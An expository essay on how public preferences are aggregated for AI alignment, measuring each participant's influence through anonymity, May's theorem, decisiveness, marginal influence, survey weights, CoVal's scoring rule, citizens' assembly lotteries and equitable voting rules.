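# Equal influence of individuals when public preferences are aggregated for AI alignment

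## Two-step aggregation and how to measure one person's influence

Collective alignment means using the public's stated preferences to set how an AI model behaves. A developer asks a sample of people what the model should do and combines their answers into something that can guide its training. The developer can combine the answers in one step, counting every participant once, or use two-step aggregation, combining them first within groups (such as countries or clusters of people with similar opinions) and then across groups. Two-step aggregation can give a member of one group many times the influence of a member of another.

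Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people, 900 in one group and 100 in another, to approve or reject a proposed principle for a chatbot. If the developer counts everyone once, each person has a 1/1,000 share in the result. If the developer instead calculates each group's approval rate and then averages the two rates, each group has a group weight (the number that multiplies its result in the second step) of one half. Each member of the large group then has 1/900 of that half, or 1/1,800. Each member of the small group has 1/100 of it, or 1/200, which is nine times as much.

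The difference can decide whether the principle reaches half approval. Suppose 360 of the 900 (40%) and 90 of the 100 (90%) approve. The direct count gives 450 out of 1,000, or 45%, while the average of the two groups' rates is 65%. Weighting the groups by 0.9 and 0.1 would return each person's influence to 1/1,000.

### What the public supplies and what the developer makes of it

Approval votes are one kind of input, but the most common kind in AI training is the comparison, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train a model. The developer first fits a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score that predicts how highly people would rate it. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is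 A's score minus B's. If 73 of 100 comparisons favour A, A's fitted score is about one point higher than B's. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

When people agree, fitting a reward model is more or less measurement. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that when they disagree, it becomes a form of preference aggregation, because one score has to represent conflicting judgments. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism and adds that the aggregation is hard to see from outside.

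With an AI constitution, a written list of principles for training a model, the public takes part at an earlier stage. In the method that Conitzer and colleagues describe, a language model revises its own answers using principles drawn from the list, and the revised answers become training examples. A model also reads a prompt, some principles and two answers, and its probability of choosing each answer becomes data for the reward model. People can then vote on the principles instead of individual answers. Anthropic tried this with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 US adults voted on existing principles or added their own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes the process from choosing a target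 population to training and evaluating a model.

OpenAI's comparable document is the Model Spec, which, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, gives the company "a shared framework for training, evaluation, and governance". For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. They ranked four answers to each prompt, explained their rankings, scored ready-made criteria for judging answers, and wrote their own. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the largest disagreements with the Model Spec into proposed changes. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside.

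So a participant's influence on the combined answers differs from her influence on the finished model. When answers are combined by voting or averaging, one person's influence can be calculated exactly, as with the 1/1,800 figure. It would be very hard to determine how one person's ranking affected a sentence of the Model Spec after a review in which staff also weighed safety policy and product plans. Exact claims about equal influence therefore apply only to the combining step, and whatever a developer does afterwards can enlarge or cancel a person's influence.

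### Anonymity and May's theorem

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has a strict standard of equal treatment called anonymity, which requires that swapping any two people's votes never changes the outcome. Averaging the two groups' approval rates fails this test. If someone in the large group who approves swaps votes with someone in the small group who rejects, the total number of approvals stays the same, but the score rises by 1/200 minus 1/1,800, or about 0.44 percentage points. If the score was just short of one half, the swap makes the principle pass.

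For a choice between two options, anonymity leaves very little room. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that combines it with two further conditions:

- Neutrality: if every vote flips, the result flips too, so the rule favours neither option.
- Positive responsiveness: if some people move towards an option and nobody moves away from it, that option wins if it was winning or tied before.

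The rule must also give exactly one result for every possible combination of votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists the requirement that a rule work for every combination as a separate condition, called universal domain.

Majority rule is the only rule that meets May's conditions. *Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009) explains that May allowed people to be indifferent, so each person votes for, votes against or abstains. By anonymity, the result can depend only on how many people do each. If equal numbers vote for and against, flipping every vote leaves those numbers unchanged, so the result must stay the same. But by neutrality the result must also reverse, so it can only be a tie. Now suppose there are more votes for than against. If the surplus supporters had abstained, the result would have been a tie. If they then vote one at a time, the first breaks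 the tie in their favor by positive responsiveness, and the rest cannot undo it. The side with more votes therefore wins, which is majority rule.

A developer who wants a different rule for a yes-or-no question has to give up one of the conditions, but it need not be anonymity. If changing a principle requires the support of two thirds of participants, everyone still counts equally, but the rule violates neutrality because it favors the existing text.

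With three or more options, the theorem no longer applies, and anonymity narrows the choice of rule much less. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank options A, B and C, and three rules that satisfy anonymity each put a different option first. Borda count, which awards points by rank, puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and recounts, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which works from head-to-head majorities, puts B first. The theorem therefore applies to a vote on whether to include one principle, but not to OpenAI's task of combining rankings of four answers.

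Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether AI developers should want anonymity at all, since a developer might prefer to give experienced evaluators more weight or to discount people who have copied each other's opinions. Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2020), in *Equitable Voting Rules*, keep the aim of equality but replace anonymity with a weaker condition, which we can call equal roles. Under this condition, for any two people, there is a way to relabel everyone that puts the first person in the second's place and never changes the outcome.

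### Decisiveness

Anonymity is a yes-or-no property. A rule that gives one group nine times the influence of another fails it, and so does a rule under which a single swap changes the outcome in one situation out of a million. We need a numerical measure of influence to tell such cases apart.

Decisiveness is the probability that one person's vote changes the outcome, given a stated model of how the others vote. To calculate it, Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, require both the voting rule and a probability for every combination of votes. The usual model has everyone vote by flipping a fair coin, which makes all combinations equally likely. Decisiveness under this coin-flip model is called the Banzhaf index, after a paper that John Banzhaf published in 1965.

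Suppose nine people vote directly on a principle and the majority wins. One person's vote changes the outcome only if the other eight split four to four. If each of those eight votes by a fair coin flip, there are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely combinations of votes, and 70 of them split evenly. Each person's decisiveness is therefore 70/256, or about 0.27.

The same calculation applies to the 1,000 people in the opening case if the developer adopts the principle whenever the score exceeds one half. When everyone counts once, each person's decisiveness is about 0.025. When the developer averages the two group rates, it is about 0.076 for a member of the small group and about 0.008 for a member of the large one, again a ratio of about nine to one.

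The coin-flip figure is nearly useless for predicting how often one person will tip a real vote, because people don't actually answer by coin flip and the results are very sensitive to that assumption. If each of the others approves with probability 0.6, decisiveness in the vote of nine falls only from 0.27 to 0.23, but in a direct vote of 1,001 people it falls from about 0.025 to roughly 3 in 100 billion.

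The coin-flip model is useful for comparing people's influence under a given rule. Laruelle, Valenciano Llovera and Martínez Rico (2004), in *Success versus decisiveness*, call equal probabilities the most natural choice for normative purposes. This makes sense because the model assumes nothing about who holds which opinion, so any inequality in influence comes from the rule. But the model also ignores the fact that members of most groups tend to agree with one another.

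### Marginal influence

Many procedures, such as reward models and lists of principles with approval rates, produce a score rather than a verdict. The natural measure of one person's influence is then marginal influence, which is how far the score moves when that person changes an answer. In the opening case, a person who switches from rejecting to approving moves the direct average by 1/1,000. She moves the average of the two group rates by 1/1,800 if she belongs to the larger group and by 1/200 if she belongs to the smaller one.

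Calculating these figures requires no model of how the others vote, because one person's change moves an average by the same amount whatever everyone else answered. Only averages, including weighted ones, have this property. Conitzer and colleagues describe three evaluators who rate an answer from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6 and the third thinks it deserves a 3, so their honest ratings average 5. If the third exaggerates and reports 0, the average drops to 4, but the median, the middle rating, stays at 6.

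The example is about strategic exaggeration, but it also shows that marginal influence under the median depends on where a person's rating falls among the others. If the ratings were instead 3, 5 and 8, the middle evaluator could move the median from 5 to 7 by raising her rating to 7, while the one who gave a 3 could not move it by going lower. The median is still anonymous, because any of the three could have been the one in the middle. For rules other than averages, anyone making a claim about marginal influence has to specify the starting answers.

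### When the measures disagree

Decisiveness and marginal influence both came out at about nine to one in the opening case, but they can differ. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each form a group of their own, with group weights of 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. The score moves by 3/7 when Ana changes her vote and by 2/7 when Ben or Chloe does, so Ana has one and a half times the marginal influence of either.

Suppose the developer now adopts the principle if the score exceeds one half. Any two approvals are enough (even 2/7 + 2/7 is 4/7), but Ana's approval alone is not. As long as nobody abstains, this is majority rule among three people, so it satisfies anonymity and gives each person a decisiveness of 1/2 under the coin-flip model. Ana has more influence than Ben if the developer publishes the score, but the same influence if it publishes only the verdict.

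Weights of 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7 produce a different mismatch. Ben and Chloe still move the score by 1/7 each, but Ana now decides the verdict alone, so her decisiveness is 1 and theirs is 0.

Unequal weights violate anonymity only if swapping two people's votes can change a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists majority rules with unequal weights among the rules that violate anonymity, which is slightly too broad. It defines a rule by the result it gives for each combination of votes, so two sets of weights that always give the same results are the same rule. Weights of 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7 always give the same results as equal weights, so they don't violate anonymity.

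Group weights alone do not show how much influence people have, and "equal influence" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the measure. The measure would usually be decisiveness for a yes-or-no decision and marginal influence for a score. A developer who computes a score and then applies a cut-off has to say which of the two it cares about.

### Getting what one wants

None of these measures captures how often a person gets the result she voted for. Laruelle and colleagues call this success, or satisfaction, and criticise writers on voting power for confusing it with decisiveness. They generalise an equation from the political theorist Brian Barry, in which success equals decisiveness plus luck. Luck is the probability that a person gets the result she voted for when her own vote made no difference.

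In the direct vote of nine, under the coin-flip model, where all combinations of votes are equally likely, a person's success is about 0.64, of which 0.27 is decisiveness and 0.36 is luck (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Success and decisiveness are easy to confuse because, in this model, twice a person's success equals one plus her decisiveness under any voting rule, so either number gives the other. Laruelle and colleagues prove that the coin-flip model is the only one in which this holds for every rule. For example, if the other eight people always vote as she does, her success is 1 but her decisiveness is 0.

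Even when votes are modeled as coin flips, two people can be equally likely to cast a decisive vote but not equally likely to get the result they want. Suppose nine people adopt a principle only if all of them approve. Whether a given person votes yes or no, her vote is decisive with probability 1/256, the chance that the other eight all approve. But if she wants the principle, she gets it with probability 1/256, and if she opposes it, she is certain to block it. Where a developer already has a document in force and the public votes on amendments, people who like the current text have the opponent's advantage.

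Laruelle and colleagues think success matters more to voters than decisiveness does, and some theorists accordingly choose group weights to raise expected satisfaction. That aim is reasonable, but it differs from equal influence. Suppose that in the opening case the 900 always vote one way and the 100 always vote the other. A direct majority vote is anonymous, but the 100 lose every time. A developer may find this intolerable and give the small group more weight, accepting unequal influence in order to spread satisfaction more evenly. Equal group weights would not quite achieve that here, because when one group is unanimously in favour and the other unanimously against, the average of the two rates is always exactly 50%.

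## Who is asked and how many answers each person gives

A developer can count every answer equally and still give people very unequal influence, because some people never receive the questions and some answer many more than others. Both happened in OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment study, before anyone sorted the participants into groups.

OpenAI required its roughly 1,000 participants to read English, although they could explain their rankings in their native language. About a third lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. Relative to population, the US therefore had around eleven times as many participants as the rest of the world. Participants came from 19 countries, including Japan, but people there who read only Japanese had no influence.

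OpenAI had a reasoning model apply the Model Spec to the same prompts and rank the same four answers. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They never read the Spec, so the 80% measures their agreement with one model's reading of a document that OpenAI calls underspecified. OpenAI had also trained that model on data about human preferences, which may have raised the agreement regardless of what the Spec says. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

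### Five prompts or twenty

Ranking four answers amounts to six pairwise comparisons. A participant who reviewed 20 prompts therefore supplied 120 comparisons, and one who reviewed five supplied 30. If a developer pools all the comparisons and counts each once, the first person has four times the influence of the second.

Suppose 500 people review 20 prompts each and another 500 review five each. The first group supplies 10,000 of the 12,500 reviews, or 80%. If its members agree with the Model Spec 85% of the time and the others agree 60% of the time, agreement is 80% across all reviews but 72.5% when averaged over people. OpenAI's statement that people agreed about 80% of the time "on average" could refer to either calculation.

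The fix is to divide each answer's weight by the number of answers the person gave. Each of the 20 reviews then counts as 1/20 and each of the five as 1/5, so each person's answers add up to one.

This works when all the answers are combined into a single result, such as an overall agreement rate, but it can make influence unequal when each prompt has its own result. Suppose 16 people review the same prompt, and eight of them reviewed 20 prompts in all while the other eight reviewed five. With the corrected weights, the eight who reviewed fewer prompts have 80% of the influence on that prompt. Without the correction, all 16 have equal influence on it, but half of them take part in four times as many decisions. A developer can avoid this choice only by giving everyone the same number of prompts.

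### Survey weights and their cost

When a group is underrepresented in a survey sample, the standard remedy is to multiply each member's answers by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If a group makes up 20% of the population but only 50 of 1,000 participants, each member gets a weight of 4 and everyone else gets about 0.84. The group then has 20% of the influence, matching its share of the population.

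Participants' influence now differs by a factor of almost five. This is deliberate, because the weights treat participants as stand-ins for people who weren't asked. A weighted survey can therefore be called equal only in the sense that it gives each member of the population an equal share of influence.

Weighting makes the result noisier. If all answers are independent and equally variable, a weighted average is as precise as an unweighted one from a sample of size (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights). In the example, that size is 1,000²/1,474, or about 679 people. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, grows by about 21%.

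Weighting can be worth the loss of precision. If 90% of the small group and 40% of the others approve a principle, the true rate in the population is 50%, but the unweighted sample would give 42.5% on average. Weighting removes this error of 7.5 percentage points and raises the standard error from about 1.6 points to 1.9.

By the same formula, correcting for unequal numbers of answers reduces the 12,500 reviews to the equivalent of 8,000, if the reviews are independent. They probably aren't, since one person's answers tend to resemble each other. In that case, the twentieth review from the same person adds little even without the correction, so the real loss is smaller.

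The trade-off in weighting is worse when a group has hardly any members in the sample. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, studied the volunteers for Climate Assembly UK, a panel of 110 residents that met in 2020. Only 4 of the 1,715 volunteers were "not at all concerned" about climate change, compared with about 6% of the population, which corresponds to 6.5 of the 110 seats. In a weighted survey of the volunteers, the views attributed to that 6% would come from four people, each counting about 25 times as much as the average volunteer. The 1,715 answers would be about as precise as 720 equally weighted ones.

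Weights also correct only for the characteristics used to calculate them. A developer can weight up the Japanese participants in a study like OpenAI's until Japan has its proper share, but those participants will still all be people who read English.

### The fourth root in CoVal

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published a dataset built from the same study. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Each participant saw six ready-made criteria per prompt. No one else saw or rated any criteria that a participant added. After language models filtered out unusable material, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained, with an average of 16.7 participants per prompt.

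The full version of the dataset includes a rule for scoring chatbot answers. Each criterion that an answer satisfies contributes its mean rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The researchers add up these contributions, divide the sum by the highest achievable score for that prompt, and average the results over the prompts.

If one of a criterion's n raters raises her rating by a point, the mean rises by 1/n. The contribution is the mean multiplied by the fourth root of n, so it rises by that multiplier divided by n. For the sole rater of a self-written criterion, the contribution rises by 1. For each of 16 raters of a shared criterion, the mean rises by 1/16 and the multiplier is 2, so the contribution rises by 1/8. The table compares this multiplier with some alternatives.

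| Multiplier for a criterion with n raters | Multiplier when n = 16 | Effect of one point from one of the 16 | Effect of one point from a sole rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain mean) | 1 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Fourth root of n (CoVal) | 2 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Square root of n | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| n (sum of ratings) | 16 | 1 | 1 |

Only summing the ratings gives every rating the same marginal influence. Under CoVal's rule, a participant who writes a criterion and rates it 10 contributes as much to the score as 16 people who rate a shared criterion 5 on average. One self-written criterion also gives a participant more influence than all six shared criteria combined, since raising each of those six ratings by one point adds only 6/8 of a point to the score.

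Dividing by the highest achievable score complicates the amounts, because changing a rating can also change the divisor. But if the highest score is the sum of the positive contributions, the eight-to-one ratio still holds between two positively rated criteria that an answer satisfies, because both enter the fraction in the same way.

Hitzig and colleagues chose the fourth root to give more weight to criteria with more raters, "with diminishing returns". This choice has some merit, because a self-written criterion has only one rater by the study's design, and other participants might have liked it if they had seen it. With a plain sum, the six criteria that the researchers supplied would each get 16 times the weight of anything a participant wrote, only because everyone saw them. The fourth root reduces that difference, but it gives participants who write criteria more influence than those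 who only rate them. A further round in which people rated each other's criteria would have solved both problems, but it would have taken more of everyone's time.

The researchers also released CoVal-core, a shortened version made using a language model and human review. They merged repetitive criteria and kept up to four per prompt, choosing those with the highest average ratings that are compatible with one another. About 95% of prompts have four. An answer's score is the share of its prompt's criteria that it satisfies.

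Here a person's ratings matter only if they change which criteria are kept. Raising a rating by one point usually changes nothing, but it can change a quarter of the score for that prompt if the criterion is on the edge of being selected. In one example, about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list included a request for relevant Islamic context and a request to avoid religious commentary. The core list included neither as a separate criterion. Hitzig and colleagues say the core version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

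The two versions distribute influence very differently but produced surprisingly similar results. The researchers tested them on 140 prompts with 982 participants, 297 of whom were new to the project. On pairs of answers, the full version matched the participants' combined ranking 75% of the time and the core version 76%. The two versions agreed with each other on about 90% of pairs. At least on these answers, which were mostly rewrites of one another, predictive accuracy is no reason to prefer either version, so the choice has to depend on how much influence each person should have.

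### Equal chances instead of equal votes

A lottery can also give people equal influence. The organiser draws a small panel at random from the population, and each member gets one vote. In *What If We Fired All the Politicians?*, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, calls this principle "one person, one lottery ticket". Citizens' assemblies apply it to policy questions, and their members usually spend several weekends hearing experts and discussing what to recommend.

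If a fair lottery selects 110 people from a population of 60 million, each person has about a 1 in 545,000 chance of being selected. Each person selected has 1/110 of the vote. Multiplying the two gives each person an expected 1/60,000,000 of the vote, the same share they would have if everyone voted.

Whether that counts as equal influence depends on whether we judge people's chances before the draw or the result afterwards. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* distinguishes these as ex ante and ex post views of fairness. Everyone has an equal chance of being drawn, but after the draw 110 people have all the influence and nearly 60 million have none.

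The lottery also lowers everyone's decisiveness, though it remains equal. Under the coin-flip model, a panel member has a probability of about 0.076 of deciding a majority vote. Multiplying this by the chance of getting a seat gives each person about a 1 in 7 million chance of deciding the result, compared with about 1 in 10,000 in a vote of all 60 million. In return, the public gets a panel whose members have had time to study the question.

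The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's book, criticizes her proposal to replace elected politicians with randomly chosen citizens. The reviewer accuses her of rescuing democracy by "wringing the democracy out of it". This objection is stronger against a permanent government chosen by lottery than against an assembly that advises on one question, and Landemore would still let the public vote on some issues.

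### When few people volunteer

Real assemblies can't draw their members directly from the population, because most people decline. Organisers invite a random sample, and typically only 2% to 5% of recipients volunteer. For Climate Assembly UK, the invitations reached about 60,000 people. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues estimated that highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people volunteered at higher rates. A uniform draw from the volunteers would overrepresent those groups.

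Their correction uses each person's probability of volunteering, q. Suppose the organiser invites r people out of a population of n to fill k seats. Each person is invited with probability r/n and accepts with probability q. If the organiser then picks each volunteer with probability k/(r × q), everyone's overall chance of a seat is the product of these three probabilities, which is k/n because q cancels. This works like a survey weight, except that it adjusts a person's chance of getting a seat and doesn't change the weight of her vote once she is seated.

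The lowest estimated q among the Climate Assembly volunteers was 0.78%, and the average was about 2.9%. A volunteer with the lowest q would have about a 23% chance of getting a seat, and one with the average q about a 6% chance. When Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues simulated the whole process on an artificial population, everyone's overall chance of getting a seat was close to k/n. The selection method organisers used at the time gave some people less than half of k/n and others 1.3 times k/n.

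The analysis so far assumes that each invited person has their own probability of accepting. Suppose instead that people's answers are settled in advance, and take 1,000 people from the group with the lowest acceptance rate. About eight would always accept and 992 would always decline. Each of the eight then has about 128 times the ideal chance of a seat, and the rest have no chance. The group still has its fair share of seats, but chances within it are about as unequal as they could be. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues point out that anyone willing to serve still has at least about the ideal chance, and that nobody can guarantee a chance to a person who would always refuse.

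So when few people volunteer, an equal chance of selection means at most an equal offer of influence. That seems fair to someone who declines because she isn't interested, but less fair to someone who can't get away from work or find childcare. The assemblies that Landemore describes pay members and cover childcare, which helps with this in a way that no selection formula can. The eight who accept may also think differently from the 992 who decline, and the four unconcerned volunteers in the climate assembly suggest that this happens on the questions that an assembly is meant to discuss.

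Most organisers also set quotas, for example that a panel of 40 must contain between 19 and 21 women. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) looked for the lottery that satisfies the quotas and gives the volunteers chances as equal as possible. Equal chances for the whole population is a different aim, and it required deliberately giving one volunteer almost four times another's chance. The quotas help people whose groups rarely volunteer, but the algorithm itself takes account only of the people in the pool.

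The new algorithm, LEXIMIN, made volunteers' chances of selection much more equal than the older one did. It makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In one assembly, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%. The older algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%. Across ten real assemblies, LEXIMIN's lowest chance was between 26% and 65% of an equal chance. The people whom the older algorithm nearly excluded tended to have many characteristics that were overrepresented among the volunteers.

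*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports that LEXIMIN is also vulnerable to manipulation. It does not limit the highest chances, so a volunteer may gain by falsely claiming traits that are scarce in the pool relative to the quotas. Minimising the highest chance instead often leaves many volunteers with no chance of selection. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that exactly equal chances are impossible when the panel has to reverse the skew of the pool. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) lets organisers choose the most random lottery that the quotas allow instead of aiming for equal chances, so that the quotas alone determine everyone's chances.

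Invitations can also create inequality. Organisers prefer to work with a limited number of municipalities, and *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) develops methods for choosing them and allotting the letters, and tests these methods on data from a German assembly on nutrition. If one city is twice as large as another, the organiser can give it twice the chance of being chosen and send the same number of letters to each chosen city. Every resident then has the same chance of getting a letter before the cities are chosen, but if both cities are chosen, residents of the smaller one are twice as likely to get one.

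An assembly on AI that represented the whole world would face these difficulties on a much larger scale. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed one in September that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang argue that rival labs and states will slow down together only if they can verify each other's conduct and have a witness they all find credible. If such an assembly had 1,000 seats and gave everyone on Earth an equal chance of selection, about 40 members would come from the United States, whereas about a third of OpenAI's 1,000 participants did.

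A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had suggested a faster first step, in which the companies would consult hundreds of millions of people through their chatbots. Online deliberations and citizens' assemblies would then revise the resulting draft. The consultation would reach far more people than any assembly, but someone who doesn't use a chatbot would have no influence on it. Landemore accepts that the participants might be unrepresentative, which would limit the first draft's legitimacy. She argues that many democratic constitutions began with exclusions at least as serious, and that later generations corrected them.

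### The developer's final decision

People with an equal say in the public's input can still have little influence on the final decision, depending on how much that input counts. Suppose 1,001 people cast equally weighted votes on a change to a chatbot's principles. Under the coin-flip model, each person has a decisiveness of about 0.025 if the majority's decision is binding. If the developer can veto the change, and is equally likely to veto or allow it, each participant's decisiveness falls to about 0.013, while the developer's is 0.5, about forty times as high. If the vote is only advice, the developer's decisiveness is 1 and each participant's is 0.

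OpenAI's study was closest to the last case. Reviewers could turn down a change that most participants wanted, and researchers reworked the proposals by hand during the review. OpenAI justified this control by saying that participants had judged prompts in isolation, without having to consider, say, how a permissive rule on political content might enable mass manipulation. That is a fair reason for not changing a policy automatically based on 1,000 rankings. But OpenAI didn't take the final proposals back to the participants, so none of them could say whether the changes matched what they had meant.

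Advice can still persuade reviewers, and equal weights at least keep it from favoring some participants over others when it reaches the reviewers. But the review can then reintroduce such an imbalance. OpenAI distinguished clarifications of the existing text from changes of principle, and said it was less likely to adopt changes to higher-priority parts of the Spec. If, for illustration, reviewers accepted 80% of the clarifications that participants want and 10% of the changes of principle, a participant who mostly wants clearer wording would have eight times as much influence over what she cares about as one who objects to the principles. Like a two-thirds requirement, such a review satisfies anonymity but not neutrality.

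Anthropic gave the public a smaller role in 2026 than in its 2023 experiment. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and some outside experts but not from the model's users. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that more than a dozen external reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official, commented on the text. One reviewer, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said that Anthropic had been open that the document was not a constitution "flowing from the governed".

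Landemore's global consultation wouldn't legally bind companies, and she compares its intended force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a plan with more leverage over American developers. A randomly selected council of 100 people would choose three AI constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. The federal government would then buy only models that follow one of the three, though companies could still train other models for other customers.

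## Majority votes in groups of equal size

A developer can aggregate preferences in two steps by dividing participants into groups of equal size, taking a majority vote in each group and adopting the option that most groups choose. This rule uses equal weights, but it violates anonymity and can let a minority of participants win.

Bartholdi and colleagues illustrate this with nine voters in three groups: 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. If voters 1 to 5 choose option A and voters 6 to 9 choose B, then A wins the first group 3–0 and the second 2–1, so A wins overall. If voters 5 and 9 swap votes, A still has five votes, but B wins the second and third groups 2–1 each and so wins overall with four votes out of nine.

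Despite this, all nine voters have the same decisiveness under the coin-flip model. Voter 1 can change her group's result only if the other two members split, which has probability 1/2. Her group can change the overall result only if the other two groups split, which also has probability 1/2. Her decisiveness is therefore 1/4, slightly below the 0.27 she would have in a direct vote among nine people.

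The nine people can vote in 512 ways, and in 54 of them (10.5%) the option with fewer votes wins. This happens only when the vote is 5–4, so four people get the option they voted for instead of five. A voter's chance of getting the option she voted for falls only slightly, from about 0.637 to 0.625.

### What equal roles mean

Bartholdi and colleagues call a rule equitable if it satisfies the condition of equal roles, as the nine-voter rule does. Voters 1 and 2 share a group, so we can put voter 1 in voter 2's place by swapping them, which never changes the outcome. To put voter 1 in voter 4's place, we exchange their whole groups, which also leaves the outcome unchanged.

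The word "role" comes from rules that people write before they know who will vote. A university might decide that the chair of a hiring committee chooses the candidate alone, and that the other members vote only if the chair is indifferent. Anyone with a complete list of possible votes and results could identify the chair, but could not tell the other members' roles apart. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that a rule is equitable exactly when all its roles are equivalent in this sense. In the nine-voter rule, the list would show who shares a group with whom, but no seat or group has special power.

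Anonymity is stricter, because it requires every assignment of people to roles to give the same results. In the nine-voter rule, a voter has no reason to prefer seat 1 to seat 4 in itself, but she has reason to care who shares her group, since two firm opponents there can always outvote her. Equal roles therefore make people equal before anyone knows their opinions, but some people may do better than others once the groups are filled.

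### Equal decisiveness without equal roles

Equal roles guarantee equal decisiveness if everyone votes independently and with the same probability of approving. Suppose we can relabel the voters so that Ana takes Ben's place without ever changing the outcome. This relabelling turns each combination of votes in which Ana is decisive into one in which Ben is decisive. Both combinations have the same number of approvals, so they are equally likely. Adding up the probabilities shows that Ana and Ben are equally decisive.

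The converse is false. *Voting Rules That Are Unbiased But Not Transitive-Symmetric* (Bhatnagar, 2019) gives a counterexample with 11 voters. Each voter has four neighbours in a network, and any two voters are either neighbours or have a neighbour in common. If a voter and her four neighbours all agree, their choice wins. Otherwise, the majority of all 11 wins. Each voter belongs to exactly five of these five-person sets, and all voters have the same decisiveness, whatever probability of approving they share. But the network is so irregular that any relabelling that moves a voter would change the outcome for some combination of votes.

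*Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* (Dhar, Mittal and Thomas, 2026) gives a smaller example with nine voters, numbered 1 to 9. An option wins if all four members of any of these sets support it: 1234, 4569, 3789, 1457, 2568, 3679, 1259, 2678 or 1348. Any two sets share a member, so two sets can't unanimously support different options. If no set is unanimous, the majority wins. Each voter is in four sets and has a decisiveness of about 0.266 under the coin-flip model.

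Voter 1 nevertheless has a different role from voter 2. Voter 4 is in three of voter 1's four sets, while nobody else is in more than two of voter 2's, so no relabelling that leaves the rule unchanged can put voter 1 in voter 2's place. Decisiveness doesn't capture this difference because it measures only how often a person matters, not whose support they depend on.

Equal decisiveness can also depend on how likely people are to approve. Dhar and colleagues study rules that are neutral, never tie and never make an option lose because it gained support. For 16 voters, some of these rules give everyone equal decisiveness under the coin-flip model, where each person has a 50% chance of approving, but none does so for every shared probability of approving. A rule that gives equal decisiveness at 50% might not do so at 60%.

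The difficulty comes from even splits. If four people vote and two vote each way, one of the two pairs has to win. Three of the six possible pairs therefore win, which gives six places to divide among four people. Equality for every probability would require each person to be in 1.5 winning pairs, which is impossible. Dhar and colleagues prove that this obstacle exists exactly when the number of voters is a power of two (other than one). Equal roles are harder to achieve. John Isbell asked in 1960 for which even numbers of voters they are possible, and the question is still open.

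None of this should be a problem for a developer with 1,000 participants, because 1,000 is not a power of two. The developer could also accept ties and settle them with a coin toss, which treats everyone alike. In a direct vote of 1,000 people under the coin-flip model of voting, the probability of a tie is only about 2.5%.

### How few people can win

A winning coalition is a set of voters who settle the outcome whenever they all agree. In the nine-voter rule, voters 1, 2, 4 and 5 form one. With 101 groups of 101 people, the smallest winning coalition has 51 people in each of 51 groups. That is 2,601 of 10,201 people, or 25.5%, so an option can win with nearly three quarters of the participants against it. The minimum gets closer to one quarter as the groups grow in size and number.

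More layers further lower the share of people needed to win. Suppose 81 people form 27 groups of three, the 27 results form nine groups of three, and so on until one result remains. An option needs two of three votes at each of the four layers, so 2⁴ = 16 of the 81 people can win. With n people in such a system, the smallest winning coalition has n^(log 2 / log 3) members, or about n^0.63.

Groups of three minimize the coalition needed to win under repeated majority votes with equal roles. An option needs five of nine votes in a single group, but only four if the members vote in three groups of three and a majority of the groups decides. Bartholdi and colleagues extend this comparison to every group size by induction. They show that a majority of d groups, which is at least (d + 1)/2, is never less than d to the power 0.63.

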